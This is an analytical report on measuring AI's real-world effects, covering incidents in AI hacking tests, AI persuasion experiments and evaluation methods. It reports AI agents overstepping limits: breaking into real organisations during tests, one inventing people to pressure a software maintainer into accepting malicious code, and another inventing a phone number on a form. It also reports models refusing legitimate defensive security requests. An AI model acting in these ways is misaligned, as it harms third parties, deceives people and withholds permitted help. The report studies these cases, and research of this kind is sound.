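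Security experts could also recognise much of what the models did. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, but that familiar precautions, such as giving each account as little access as possible, are still the right ones. OpenAI puts more weight on the models' ability to find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. These views can both be true, because the models found unknown flaws but relied heavily on stolen credentials once they were inside. If the old precautions still help, a forecast of harm depends heavily on how many organisations have taken them.

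The main change in the Hugging Face intrusion was that no person had chosen the company as a target. AI had already done most of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, so Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) overstates the difference when it contrasts the intrusion with earlier attacks in which AI only wrote code or phishing messages or automated single tasks.

Many threat models were built around the wrong kind of attacker. The cyber risk models of December 2025, for example, multiplied a number of criminal or state groups by the number of attacks each would make, so they would not have counted a company testing its own AI model. Ransomware criminals look for victims who can pay, but the AI models attacked to get test answers, so a list of likely victims based on money would have been little use. The attackers also had the computing budget of a leading AI company,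 which few criminals could match.

This mistake matters for policy because companies use capability tests mainly to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. The Hugging Face intrusion came from models that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards, one of which was never going to be public. Rules about release don't cover such internal testing. A forecast based only on human criminals missed the general danger, which was foreseeable because Barnett and Thiergart had already considered in 2024 that AI systems might act on their own.

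### Other incidents during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one incident, malicious code ran on 15 real systems before a public software library's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

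These cases fit AISI's April prediction closely. The models succeeded against weak defences, and apparently against organisations that weren't watching.

AISI had an incident of its own in late July. In a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it thought that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

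The two reviews give very different rates:

| Review | Runs with an incident | Share of runs | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% | Break-ins at real organisations |
| AISI | 10 of 122 | 8% | Any action outside the limits of the test |

AISI's rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but AISI also used a much broader definition. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. In both reviews, the models ran without the protections that companies add for the public. Neither rate therefore estimates how often a model in ordinary use would attack someone. The difference shows how much such a rate can depend on the task and the rules for counting.

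A model's hacking score also wouldn't show how it acts when it realises that a target is real. In Anthropic's review, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while a newer research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Anthropic thinks more advanced models may behave better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's results give some reason for caution, because Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in that exercise, took nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

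### Defenders use AI too

A language model that sorts Hugging Face's security alerts helped detect the intrusion by picking out a combination of signals that revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, work out what had happened and separate real damage from decoys. It says this took hours rather than the usual days. It also changed its alarms so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which would make the same attack harder to repeat.

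AISI also used advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems and fixed what it found. The methods that took the most human effort produced the most useful results. This is similar to the experience of the British government teams who thought that how they used a model mattered more than which one they chose.

However, defenders can't always use the best models. When Hugging Face asked leading commercial models to analyze the attackers' commands, the safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. In AISI's simulated attack, that model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match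 frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Criminals can download GLM-5.2 too. When a closed model gains a new hacking ability, its safeguards may therefore give defenders several months before open models catch up, unless an attacker bypasses the safeguards sooner. AISI cautions that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large recent improvements.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often safeguards hinder defenders. They work at Scale AI, which supplies and evaluates data for AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests, all with a legitimate purpose, from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students used three models from 2024, and the researchers classified 291 of the answers (12.2 per cent) as refusals.

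Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes these 12.2 per cent as outright refusals, but the paper's definition also includes answers that deflected the question or were too general to act on. The rate of outright refusals must therefore be lower, unless every case was an outright refusal.

The models most often refused requests for some of the work that matters most during an attack. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs. When students said they had permission, the models refused more often (21.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for other requests). When the researchers rewrote refused requests to leave out the claim of permission, the rate dropped from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Simply asking again might have produced part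 of that drop.

The refusal rate doesn't measure the harm from each refusal, which may be a minute of rewriting for a student or a lost server for the team. The models are also old, and developers may have improved or tightened their safeguards since. But the Hugging Face case shows that the problem still existed during a real emergency in July 2026.

AISI and the companies usually test models' hacking ability with some protections switched off, because they want to know the most that an attacker could achieve. Defenders who obey the rules get the protected version, so they can end up able to do much less with the same model than attackers who get around the protections. A forecast that assumes both sides can do everything the model did in the test will therefore be too optimistic about defence. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which should reduce Hugging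 Face's disadvantage.

### Have attacks caused more harm?

A list of disclosed incidents can't show whether AI has increased the total harm from cyber attacks. To find out, researchers need counts of attempts, break-ins and losses collected the same way before and after the models became available.

Even good records could mislead, because AI changes how many attacks people notice. In an invented example, attackers break into 1,000 companies in one year, and the victims detect 40 per cent of the intrusions. The next year, better defences reduce the intrusions to 800, but AI monitoring raises the detection rate to 60 per cent. Recorded intrusions rise from 400 to 480, although real ones have fallen by a fifth. Records can also understate harm. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, so a survey of victims would have missed both.

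The evidence on cyber tests is therefore mixed. The tests correctly indicated that models could carry out long attacks on weak networks, but a test that counted only complete, unaided attacks would have predicted the espionage campaign too late. Threat models that assumed human attackers were wrong about who the attacker would be in the Hugging Face case. We can't determine from these incidents how much more money or data people have lost.

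### AI against professional persuaders

Persuasion is easier to test safely than hacking, because researchers can run the real activity with volunteers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run from October 2025 to May 2026. In three of them, British participants rated how much they agreed with a political position, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

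The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The AI still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
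| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Next, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what it would have written in their place. Adaptation like this might close the gap in the real world, but the debaters' average effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance.

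Restricting the AI to shorter, slower replies made a much bigger difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were accurate.

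So the advantage depends on people reading long replies. Participants earned about £12 an hour for taking part. Someone who gets an unexpected political message on a phone can stop reading after the first line and miss the AI's other 36 claims.

### Donations and fading effects

Campaigners want people to act, and opinions are only a proxy for that. In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

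The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. That makes the AI about three times as effective, but the ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is much more certain. This is good evidence that its advantage can extend from opinions to behaviour, at least for small sums. Earlier research had given some reason to doubt this, having found that messages full of information were less effective at moving people to real political action.

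In September 2026, the researchers followed up with the participants. In the political experiments, 2,782 people responded five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

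The score straight after the conversation was almost seven times too high as a measure of lasting opinion change. It still correctly predicted who would do better, because the AI kept a small lead of 1.5 points. Most persuasion tests would miss the fading of the effect if they measured opinions only once.

### From a conversation to an election

Researchers, AI developers and commentators have warned that AI with this ability could greatly disrupt politics. Forecasting an election from the experiments also requires estimating how many voters the AI reaches, when it reaches them and what the other side is doing.

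Suppose a campaign's AI has a full conversation with 5 per cent of voters. Suppose also that a shift of one point on the opinion scale moves one voter in a hundred, which is a generous assumption because agreeing with a policy is different from changing one's vote. The effect on the campaign's share of the vote would be roughly:

| Situation | Calculation | Change in vote share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations just before the vote | 5% × 12.9 | 0.6 points |
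| Conversations several months earlier | 5% × 1.9 | 0.1 points |
| Just before the vote, replacing human persuaders | 5% × (12.9 − 7.3) | 0.3 points |
| Just before the vote, while a rival's equally good AI reaches another 4% | (5% − 4%) × 12.9 | 0.1 points |

Every row has the same persuasion score just after the conversation, but the largest result is almost seven times the smallest before rounding. A change of 0.6 points would decide only a very close election.

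Getting voters to have these conversations may be the hardest part for a campaign. If one in ten voters who receive a message stays for the whole conversation, the campaign has to contact at least half the electorate to persuade 5 per cent of it this way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see political material generally varies far more than its persuasiveness. They also cite a study of 59 experiments that found small effects from political advertising. But AI makes extra conversations cheap, and a voter might have many. Nobody in these experiments talked to a campaign's AI every week for a year, so the results can't show whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

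Competing messages could matter as much as exposure, but participants heard from only one persuader in each conversation. The calculation above assumes that two equally good campaigns cancel each other out, but the one that speaks last might have an advantage, or a voter who hears both might ignore them. If the campaigns do cancel out, the company that supplies the AI may gain some of the power, since it can decide which positions its model will argue for. A forecaster who looked only for one campaign gaining votes from another would miss that shift.

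Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for text conversations with the public. Some voters are therefore exposed, but it's unclear how many votes change as a result. Election results don't measure the effect either. A party that uses AI may gain two points because of the economy or its candidate, and one that gains nothing might have lost votes without AI.

The same difficulty applies to warnings about the 2024 elections. These experiments can't show that the warnings were right, because they mostly used newer models, and a 2023 review of earlier research found that AI was on average no more persuasive than people. A normal-looking result wouldn't have proved the warnings wrong either. A campaign could get closer to an answer by choosing at random which voters its AI contacts and comparing how those voters and the rest say they voted.

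## Which evaluation designs test more of the path to real effects?

A political campaign could run a randomised trial of an effect it cares about by choosing at random which voters its AI contacts. Few AI evaluations measure real effects so directly. Most only score the model, but several designs test more of the path to real effects if evaluators accept the extra time, cost or risk.

### Randomised trials with people

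In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who may use an AI system, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so the trial tests whether what a system can do carries over to what its users achieve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts rules from medicine, economics and psychology into 33 guidelines for such trials. Researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its range, the comparison group and the study period. Claims that go beyond these details need more evidence.

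The guidelines allow several comparison groups, including people with no tool, another tool or whatever they would normally use. For tests of misuse, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that the comparison group should have web search and other ordinary resources, because withholding them would exaggerate what the AI adds. They also say the AI should be tested on the task alone. If it does as well alone as people do with it, the users may only be passing on its answers.

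Keeping AI away from the comparison group is getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI, that participants may use chatbots after hours, and that people who know each other may share information. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it and a fifth of the AI group ignores it. The success rate is then 15 per cent in the comparison group and 26 per cent in the AI group, so the measured gain is 11 points instead of 20. If the researchers have logged who used AI, they can recover the 20 points by dividing 11 by the difference between the shares of each group that used it (0.80 − 0.25). This works only if assignment to a group affects people's results solely through their use of AI.

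This problem is worst in software research. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, cites METR's finding that 30 to 50 per cent of developers held back tasks in its 2026 follow-up. It proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. This would show what a new release adds, but a series of modest gains could obscure a large cumulative effect, since four releases that each raise output by 20 per cent would together roughly double it.

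Researchers also disagree about how many people a trial needs. The guidelines accept a new claim only if chance would produce such a strong result less than 0.5 per cent of the time, because early false findings could mislead a young field. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 5 per cent but want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's power), because overlooking a dangerous model costs more than a false alarm. These are the numbers of people each group would need in an invented trial of hacking skill:

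| Success rate without and with AI | 5% false alarms, 80% power | 5% false alarms, 95% power | 0.5% false alarms, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 98 | 100 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 1,131 | 1,159 |

The two stricter standards need almost the same number of people, so the disagreement is about which mistake is worse. For a model that might help people make weapons, Vaccaro and colleagues have the better case, since a false alarm may only delay a release. But their example of an effect worth planning to detect, a fivefold uplift, is less cautious. Detecting it here would need only about 28 people per group, and a trial that small would miss a tripling about half the time. In the intrusion example, a tripling raised the number of severe events from one a year to three.

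Many published trials are even smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with 24 participants, eight in each group. They measure uplift as the result with AI divided by the result without it. If people can do the task only with AI, this ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But in a small trial, everyone in the comparison group may fail by chance. If 6 per cent of people can do a task whether or not they have AI, a trial with eight people per group still has a 24 per cent chance of producing an infinite ratio.

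*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial run of a laboratory protocol with volunteers. It concludes that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do instead of seeking statistical power, since regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such description can help explain a result, as when transcripts from the 2025 laboratory trial revealed bad advice. But estimating a completion rate for a risk model still requires enough participants.

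Trials of any size go out of date quickly, because researchers fix the model version so that everyone uses the same system, and companies have released newer models by the time the researchers publish. On a virus reconstruction task, Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. The company didn't publish the sample sizes, so some of that rise could be due to chance. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The solutions they found include shared libraries of standard tasks and test software with recorded versions, which should make it easier to repeat a trial with a new model.

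Vaccaro and colleagues would also use older trials to forecast the uplift from newer models:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

The β values are fitted to past trials and measure how much uplift has risen with each benchmark score. Researchers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast passed a threshold. This would save months, but it needs many comparable trials. Also, in the biology tests, the models' own scores poorly predicted how well novices did with them.

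Even a large, recent trial leaves out much of the path to real effects. The researchers recruit the participants and assign the task, so the trial can't measure how many people would attempt it on their own. Most trials also don't include anyone trying to stop the participants.

### Open-world evaluations

An AI agent can also attempt a real task itself. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* describes tests in which an agent works on a task that would take a person days or weeks, in a setting with live users or services. Evaluators use only a few tasks, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill they are testing, and judge it mainly by reading its logs. A test can count as an open-world evaluation without having all of these features. The paper also introduces CRUX, a project to run such tests regularly.

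CRUX's first task was to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers wanted to test whether an agent could handle certificates, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's reviewers, more than whether it could program. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an isolated virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees. The researchers also did two dry runs that stopped before submission. They told the agent it was being tested and that they would count avoidable requests for help.

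In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of an Apple rule or a software crash and once because the agent had lost the location of its credentials. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to making and submitting the app and the rest to checking whether Apple had answered. Partway through, the agent found a way, unprompted, to cut the cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour.

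A pass-or-fail score would have recorded only a success, but the logs showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The researchers think their warning about requests for help may have encouraged this. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing, so getting into the store is only a rough measure of quality.

Reading an agent's logs can show that its score is too high or too low. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass a popular coding benchmark. They also reread the logs of a test in which agents handle airline customers, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate by nearly 50 per cent how often agents could solve the same task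 five times in a row.

The App Store run tested the step from behaviour in a test to behaviour in use. It also included a real institution's response, but only Apple's response to one app. Apple might change its rules if agents submitted thousands of apps. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the researchers couldn't see how the agent would handle a rejection.

*Open-World Evaluations* describes several limits of the method. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and results can vary more between runs than between models, so a few runs aren't enough to rank the models. Experts have to judge the work, and they can miss things in logs that may reach hundreds of millions of tokens. When people help the agent, it's harder to tell what it achieved itself. The internet also changes, and a later agent might find an account of the test online.

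An agent that completes the App Store task only one time in four could have produced the same result, so the method is much more useful as an early warning than for estimating probabilities. The researchers told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

### Field tests with ordinary users

Field tests study the users that CRUX leaves out. *Real-World AI Evaluation* proposes large-scale field tests through a group called FRAME (Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation). Panels of remote participants would do realistic tasks with commercial AI systems and report when they got confused, worked around the system or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks without people, and comparing the two would show how much of the result depends on the users.

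For example, a transport company might want to know which parts of routing and customer notification it can leave to AI. The scripted sessions might show that the system reroutes a bus correctly, while the panel shows that dispatchers spend so long checking the new route that they save no time. FRAME would turn such observations into indicators that organisations can compare, such as how much work people had to redo. Sponsors would share the panels, so organisations wouldn't each have to build their own tests.

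In March 2026, FRAME was still developing this system, so the proposal had no track record. It cites a field study of generative AI at work, in which employees took on more tasks and had more fragmented days instead of gaining time. A benchmark couldn't have detected these effects. FRAME's panels might also miss some of them, because participants work through scenarios and don't have to live with the results in their own jobs.

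The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a related programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in 2024. It combines model testing, red-teaming and field tests with users. In one pilot scenario, a chatbot had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Model testing can check whether the chatbot follows this rule, red-teaming can check whether someone can trick it into revealing the plot, and field testing can check whether ordinary users come across spoilers. NIST meant the pilot mainly to try out the test environment, so it is weak evidence about downstream effects. Spoilers are also much less serious than the harms that concern regulators.

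### Exercises with live opponents

An exercise adds human opponents. In a cyber exercise, one team attacks a copy of a company's network while another watches for intruders, shuts them out and repairs the damage. Umpires decide anything the players can't do for real, such as whether the company pays a ransom. A wargame is similar, but commanders make decisions on a map or in a simulation. Both can show how opponents adapt to each other over a few hours or days, which a test against a fixed network can't.

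Joint Forces Command ran the American military's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, while it was promoting effects-based operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired general who later criticised that method, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans couldn't intercept them, then attacked their fleet with missiles and small boats. The umpires ruled that he had sunk 16 ships. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise.

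The exercise was useful because Van Riper found a weakness the planners had overlooked. But the result didn't show that a real enemy would sink 16 ships, because that number depended on how the simulation treated missiles and ship defences. The later American success was even less useful as a forecast, because the organisers had changed the rules to allow it.

A single game shows only one of many ways events could unfold, and its players may take risks they would avoid if people could die. Replaying it with the same teams is of limited help because they remember what happened, so researchers need many different teams, which is expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues list a study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, with only four to six teams in each condition. The teams with AI scored 6% lower than the others, but with so few teams the study could easily have missed a real difference.

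With enough teams, researchers could turn an exercise into a trial and decide by lot which attackers and which defenders get AI. These invented results show the share of attacks that succeed:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 10% | 5% |
| Attackers with AI | 30% | 12% |

A study that gave AI only to the attackers would find that it triples their success rate. If both sides have it, the rate rises from 10 to 12 per cent. But according to the guidelines for randomised trials, testing whether one effect depends on another takes about four times as many participants as testing a single effect. Most organisers can't run exercises that large, so exercises are usually better at revealing an unexpected response than at estimating how often it will happen.

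### Theory-based evaluation

Evaluators of public policy often can't randomise, for example when a law applies to the whole country at once. They can instead write down how the policy is supposed to work and check each step. In realist evaluation, which the sociologists Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley developed in the 1990s, the evaluator asks which mechanism produces an outcome and in which settings it operates.

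One of their examples is security cameras in car parks. Cameras might reduce theft by leading to arrests, by frightening thieves away, or by making drivers feel safer, so that more people use the car park and are around to notice a theft. The evaluator can tell these apart by counting arrests, which should rise if the cameras help catch thieves, and parked cars, which should rise if drivers feel safer. In a car park that is always full, the cameras can't work by attracting more drivers.

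AI could increase hacking by giving novices new skills or by saving experts time. Investigators should see new attackers who make beginners' mistakes if it helps novices, and familiar groups attacking more firms if it saves experts time. These mechanisms call for different responses, and investigators couldn't tell them apart from a count of attacks alone.

Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, starts from a change that has already happened. Suppose ransomware losses fall by a third after AI companies restrict help with hacking. An evaluator would check whether criminals had been using the restricted models, whether they switched to others, whether losses began to fall before the restriction, and whether something else, such as the arrest of a large criminal group, could explain the fall. The evaluator then writes a provisional account and looks for more evidence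 where it is weakest. This can make it more or less believable that the restriction helped, but it rarely shows how much of the fall the restriction caused.

In 2020 the UK government added a guide on complexity to the Magenta Book, its manual for policy evaluation. The guide encourages evaluators to map the system a policy will enter, to expect the policy's effects to change over time, and to report findings early enough for officials to adjust the policy. This approach suits AI rules well because companies and criminals will change their behavior in response to them.

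Theory-based methods need mostly interviews, records and analysts' time, so they can cover links that no experiment tests. But an evaluator can usually revise the theory until it fits the evidence. Writing down beforehand which observations would count against the theory gives some protection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly recommends that people who run trials state how they expect the AI to help and how it might fail before they collect data, because otherwise nobody can interpret a result of no effect.

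### Checking scores against later results

Any of these designs could produce results that don't predict anything. A predictive validity study checks this by comparing scores with an outcome measured later and independently. Two papers from the summer of 2026 attempt part of such a comparison.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 149 teams built AI agents to help maintain industrial equipment. Teams could see their rank on a public leaderboard, and the organisers then scored entries on a hidden test. The correlation between the two rankings would be 1 if the order stayed the same, 0 if the rankings were unrelated and −1 if the order reversed. For planning tasks, with 20 entries, it was 0.69, but average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. For carrying out the tasks, with 13 entries, it was −0.13.

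The planning correlation shows that a public rank can be fairly informative, but the other correlation is too uncertain to show much, with a plausible range of −0.64 to 0.45. If the organisers ran the hidden test only on the stronger entries, both correlations may understate how well the leaderboard separates good agents from bad ones.

Patel and colleagues want developers to rank agents partly by how well their results hold up under new conditions. They propose three tests of increasing difficulty, which they haven't run yet. An evaluator could hold back some of the scenarios, rank agents on one kind of machine and test them on another, or reword the requests and add irrelevant details. They say they would be proved wrong if, for example, rankings correlated at 0.85 or more on at least two of the three tests.

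In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on eight other tasks that should also need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or identifying someone's false beliefs. A model's rank changed by six places on average between a benchmark and a task. The average overlap between the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task was never above 0.25, where sharing one model scores 0.20 and sharing two scores 0.50. A buyer who chose a model by its benchmark rank would often have missed the best one for the task.

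Some benchmark scores did correlate strongly with task scores. WinoGrande, for example, had a correlation of 0.88 with the task about false beliefs, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a reworded version that its makers had designed to fix known flaws. Fixing a benchmark's flaws therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better predictor. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation was clearly different from zero, although 23 models are too few to rule out a real link. The models were also fairly old and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the leading systems of 2026.

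Neither paper checks scores against a downstream effect. A hidden test doesn't show whether a factory's pumps broke down less often. To find that out, researchers would have to record the scores of many systems at release and return months later to count breakdowns. Each system would add only one data point, and its maker might have withdrawn it by then. Even with 23 systems, if the measured correlation were 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

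Dangerous tasks are even harder to evaluate, because researchers can test only proxies for them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on a safe proxy predicts uplift on a similar task, then using the similarity between two tasks to estimate how likely one is to be a valid proxy for the other. In their main text, they require a proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in uplift on the other task, but in their appendix they require only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6 per cent. Their worked example uses assumed values, which would give a proxy with no similarity to the other task a 68 per cent chance of being valid. The approach is sensible, but regulators can't use it until someone collects the necessary data.

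### Matching studies to the intrusion example

In the invented intrusion example, the forecast multiplied five terms. Different studies could estimate each of them:

| Term | Value with AI | Study that could estimate it | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 200 a year | Incident records and decoy networks that attract attackers | Past rate only |
| Access | 0.5 | Authorised break-in attempts and fake phishing emails at firms that agree | Partly |
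| Completion | 0.30 | Randomised trial on a copied network | Yes, for the people and model tested |
| Escape from detection | 0.4 | Exercise with security teams who don't know when the attack will come | For current defences only |
| Severe loss | 0.25 | Insurance claims, incident reports and recovery drills | Past rate only |

Each study also has to start from the cases that succeeded in the previous one. For example, the security teams in the exercise should face attackers who have already completed an intrusion with the AI, not average hackers.

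A good trial would narrow the forecast. If 30 of 100 people with AI completed the intrusion and the other terms stayed fixed, the range would be about 2.1 to 4.0 severe events a year, compared with 0.7 to 6.5 after ten attempts.

Before release, the evaluators could then predict that 100 attempts with AI would lead to about 1.5 severe losses, compared with 0.5 without it, if access, detection and losses stayed the same.

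But no test before release can measure how many attempts criminals will make with the new model, because they haven't decided yet. Evaluators could interview former criminals, ask experts to guess, or perhaps learn from past releases, but these are all forecasts. The chance of a severe loss is also hard to know in advance, because old insurance claims reflect the backups and criminals of the time, and an AI that picks better victims could raise the losses. An exercise measures today's chance of escaping detection, but firms may change that chance as soon as they hear about the model. Only counts made after release can show how these terms changed.

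### Reproducibility and harm

Benchmark designers can object that realistic tests give up one of the main strengths of AI research, which is that everyone can run the same test, check each other's results and compare models. *Open-World Evaluations* accepts this loss because it argues that standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks a poor measure of the most advanced abilities. It recommends publishing the logs so that outsiders can at least check how the researchers interpreted a run. But if two groups run similar tests and get different results, the logs may not show whether the models, the helpers or the websites caused the difference. Benchmarks are still better for ranking models, and a standard task inside a randomised trial can keep some of their reproducibility.

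Realistic tests can also hurt people who never agreed to take part. In AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals together, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Agents in AISI's and Anthropic's hacking tests went after real targets. The CRUX researchers isolated the agent's computer, checked its progress every day and had a human make the final decision to publish, but they still didn't notice the invented phone number until later. They now recommend having a second AI monitor the agent as it works.

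Some safeguards conflict with openness. Publishing the logs of an App Store submission does little harm, but others could use the logs of a successful break-in to repeat it. For dangerous subjects, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes review study plans in advance and store them where only approved people can read them. A few outsiders could then check the work, but everyone else would have to trust them.

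A less realistic test is often the right choice for the riskiest steps on the path to real effects. An exercise on a copied network with no internet connection can include live defenders without endangering a real company. But it can't show how an attacker would choose a victim, or whether a real firm's staff would be as alert as participants who know they are in an exercise.

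## How can decisions be made while the effects remain uncertain?

Before a release, nobody can know how many criminals will use a new model, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Governments and potential victims have to decide how to prepare. All of them can sometimes choose well without knowing how much harm to expect.

### When a rough range is enough

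In the intrusion example, the forecast fell to 1.2 severe events a year if the AI helped in only one attempt in ten, and rose to 6.0 if criminals doubled their attempts. Suppose each event costs the firms 10 units of money. For 12 units a year, they can buy a safeguard that halves the number of severe events, such as a shared service that restores their files from backups. If there would be n events without it, the yearly costs are:

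without the safeguard: 10n

with the safeguard: 12 + 5n

The firms pay the same with or without the safeguard at 2.4 events, and they pay less with it above that number. At 1.2 events, they pay 18 units with it and 12 without it, so it costs them an extra 6. At 6.0 events, they pay 42 with it and 60 without it, so it saves them 18.

In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice would have. The largest possible regret is 6 units if the firms buy the safeguard and 18 if they don't. If they want to minimise the largest possible regret, they should therefore buy it, even without knowing the true number. If they want the lowest average cost, they should usually buy it too. If 1.2 and 6.0 were the only possibilities, they would have to be more than 75 per cent sure of the lower number before refusing on average cost.

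This result depends heavily on the ends of the range. With these costs, minimising the largest regret is the same as assuming the true number is 3.6, the middle of the range. If the range ran only from 1.2 to 3.0, the middle would be 2.1 and the firms would do better to refuse. An analyst can make almost any safeguard look worthwhile by adding an extreme scenario, so the ends of a range need as much scrutiny as a single estimate.

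The 12 units have to include a safeguard's indirect harms as well as its price. For example, a safeguard can block defenders' requests, as commercial models blocked Hugging Face's during its investigation.

### Planning for several futures

The research institute RAND has developed two methods for larger versions of this problem. One is assumption-based planning. According to RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a summary of James Dewar's book, unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

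Dewar sets out five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are "load-bearing" (the plan fails without them) and vulnerable to some plausible event. For each of these, they look for signposts, which are early signs that the assumption is failing. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

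In the intrusion example, one such assumption is that criminals will keep making 200 attempts a year. A rise in attacks on decoy networks would be a signpost. Checking who gets access to the model would be a shaping action, and buying the backup service would be a hedge.

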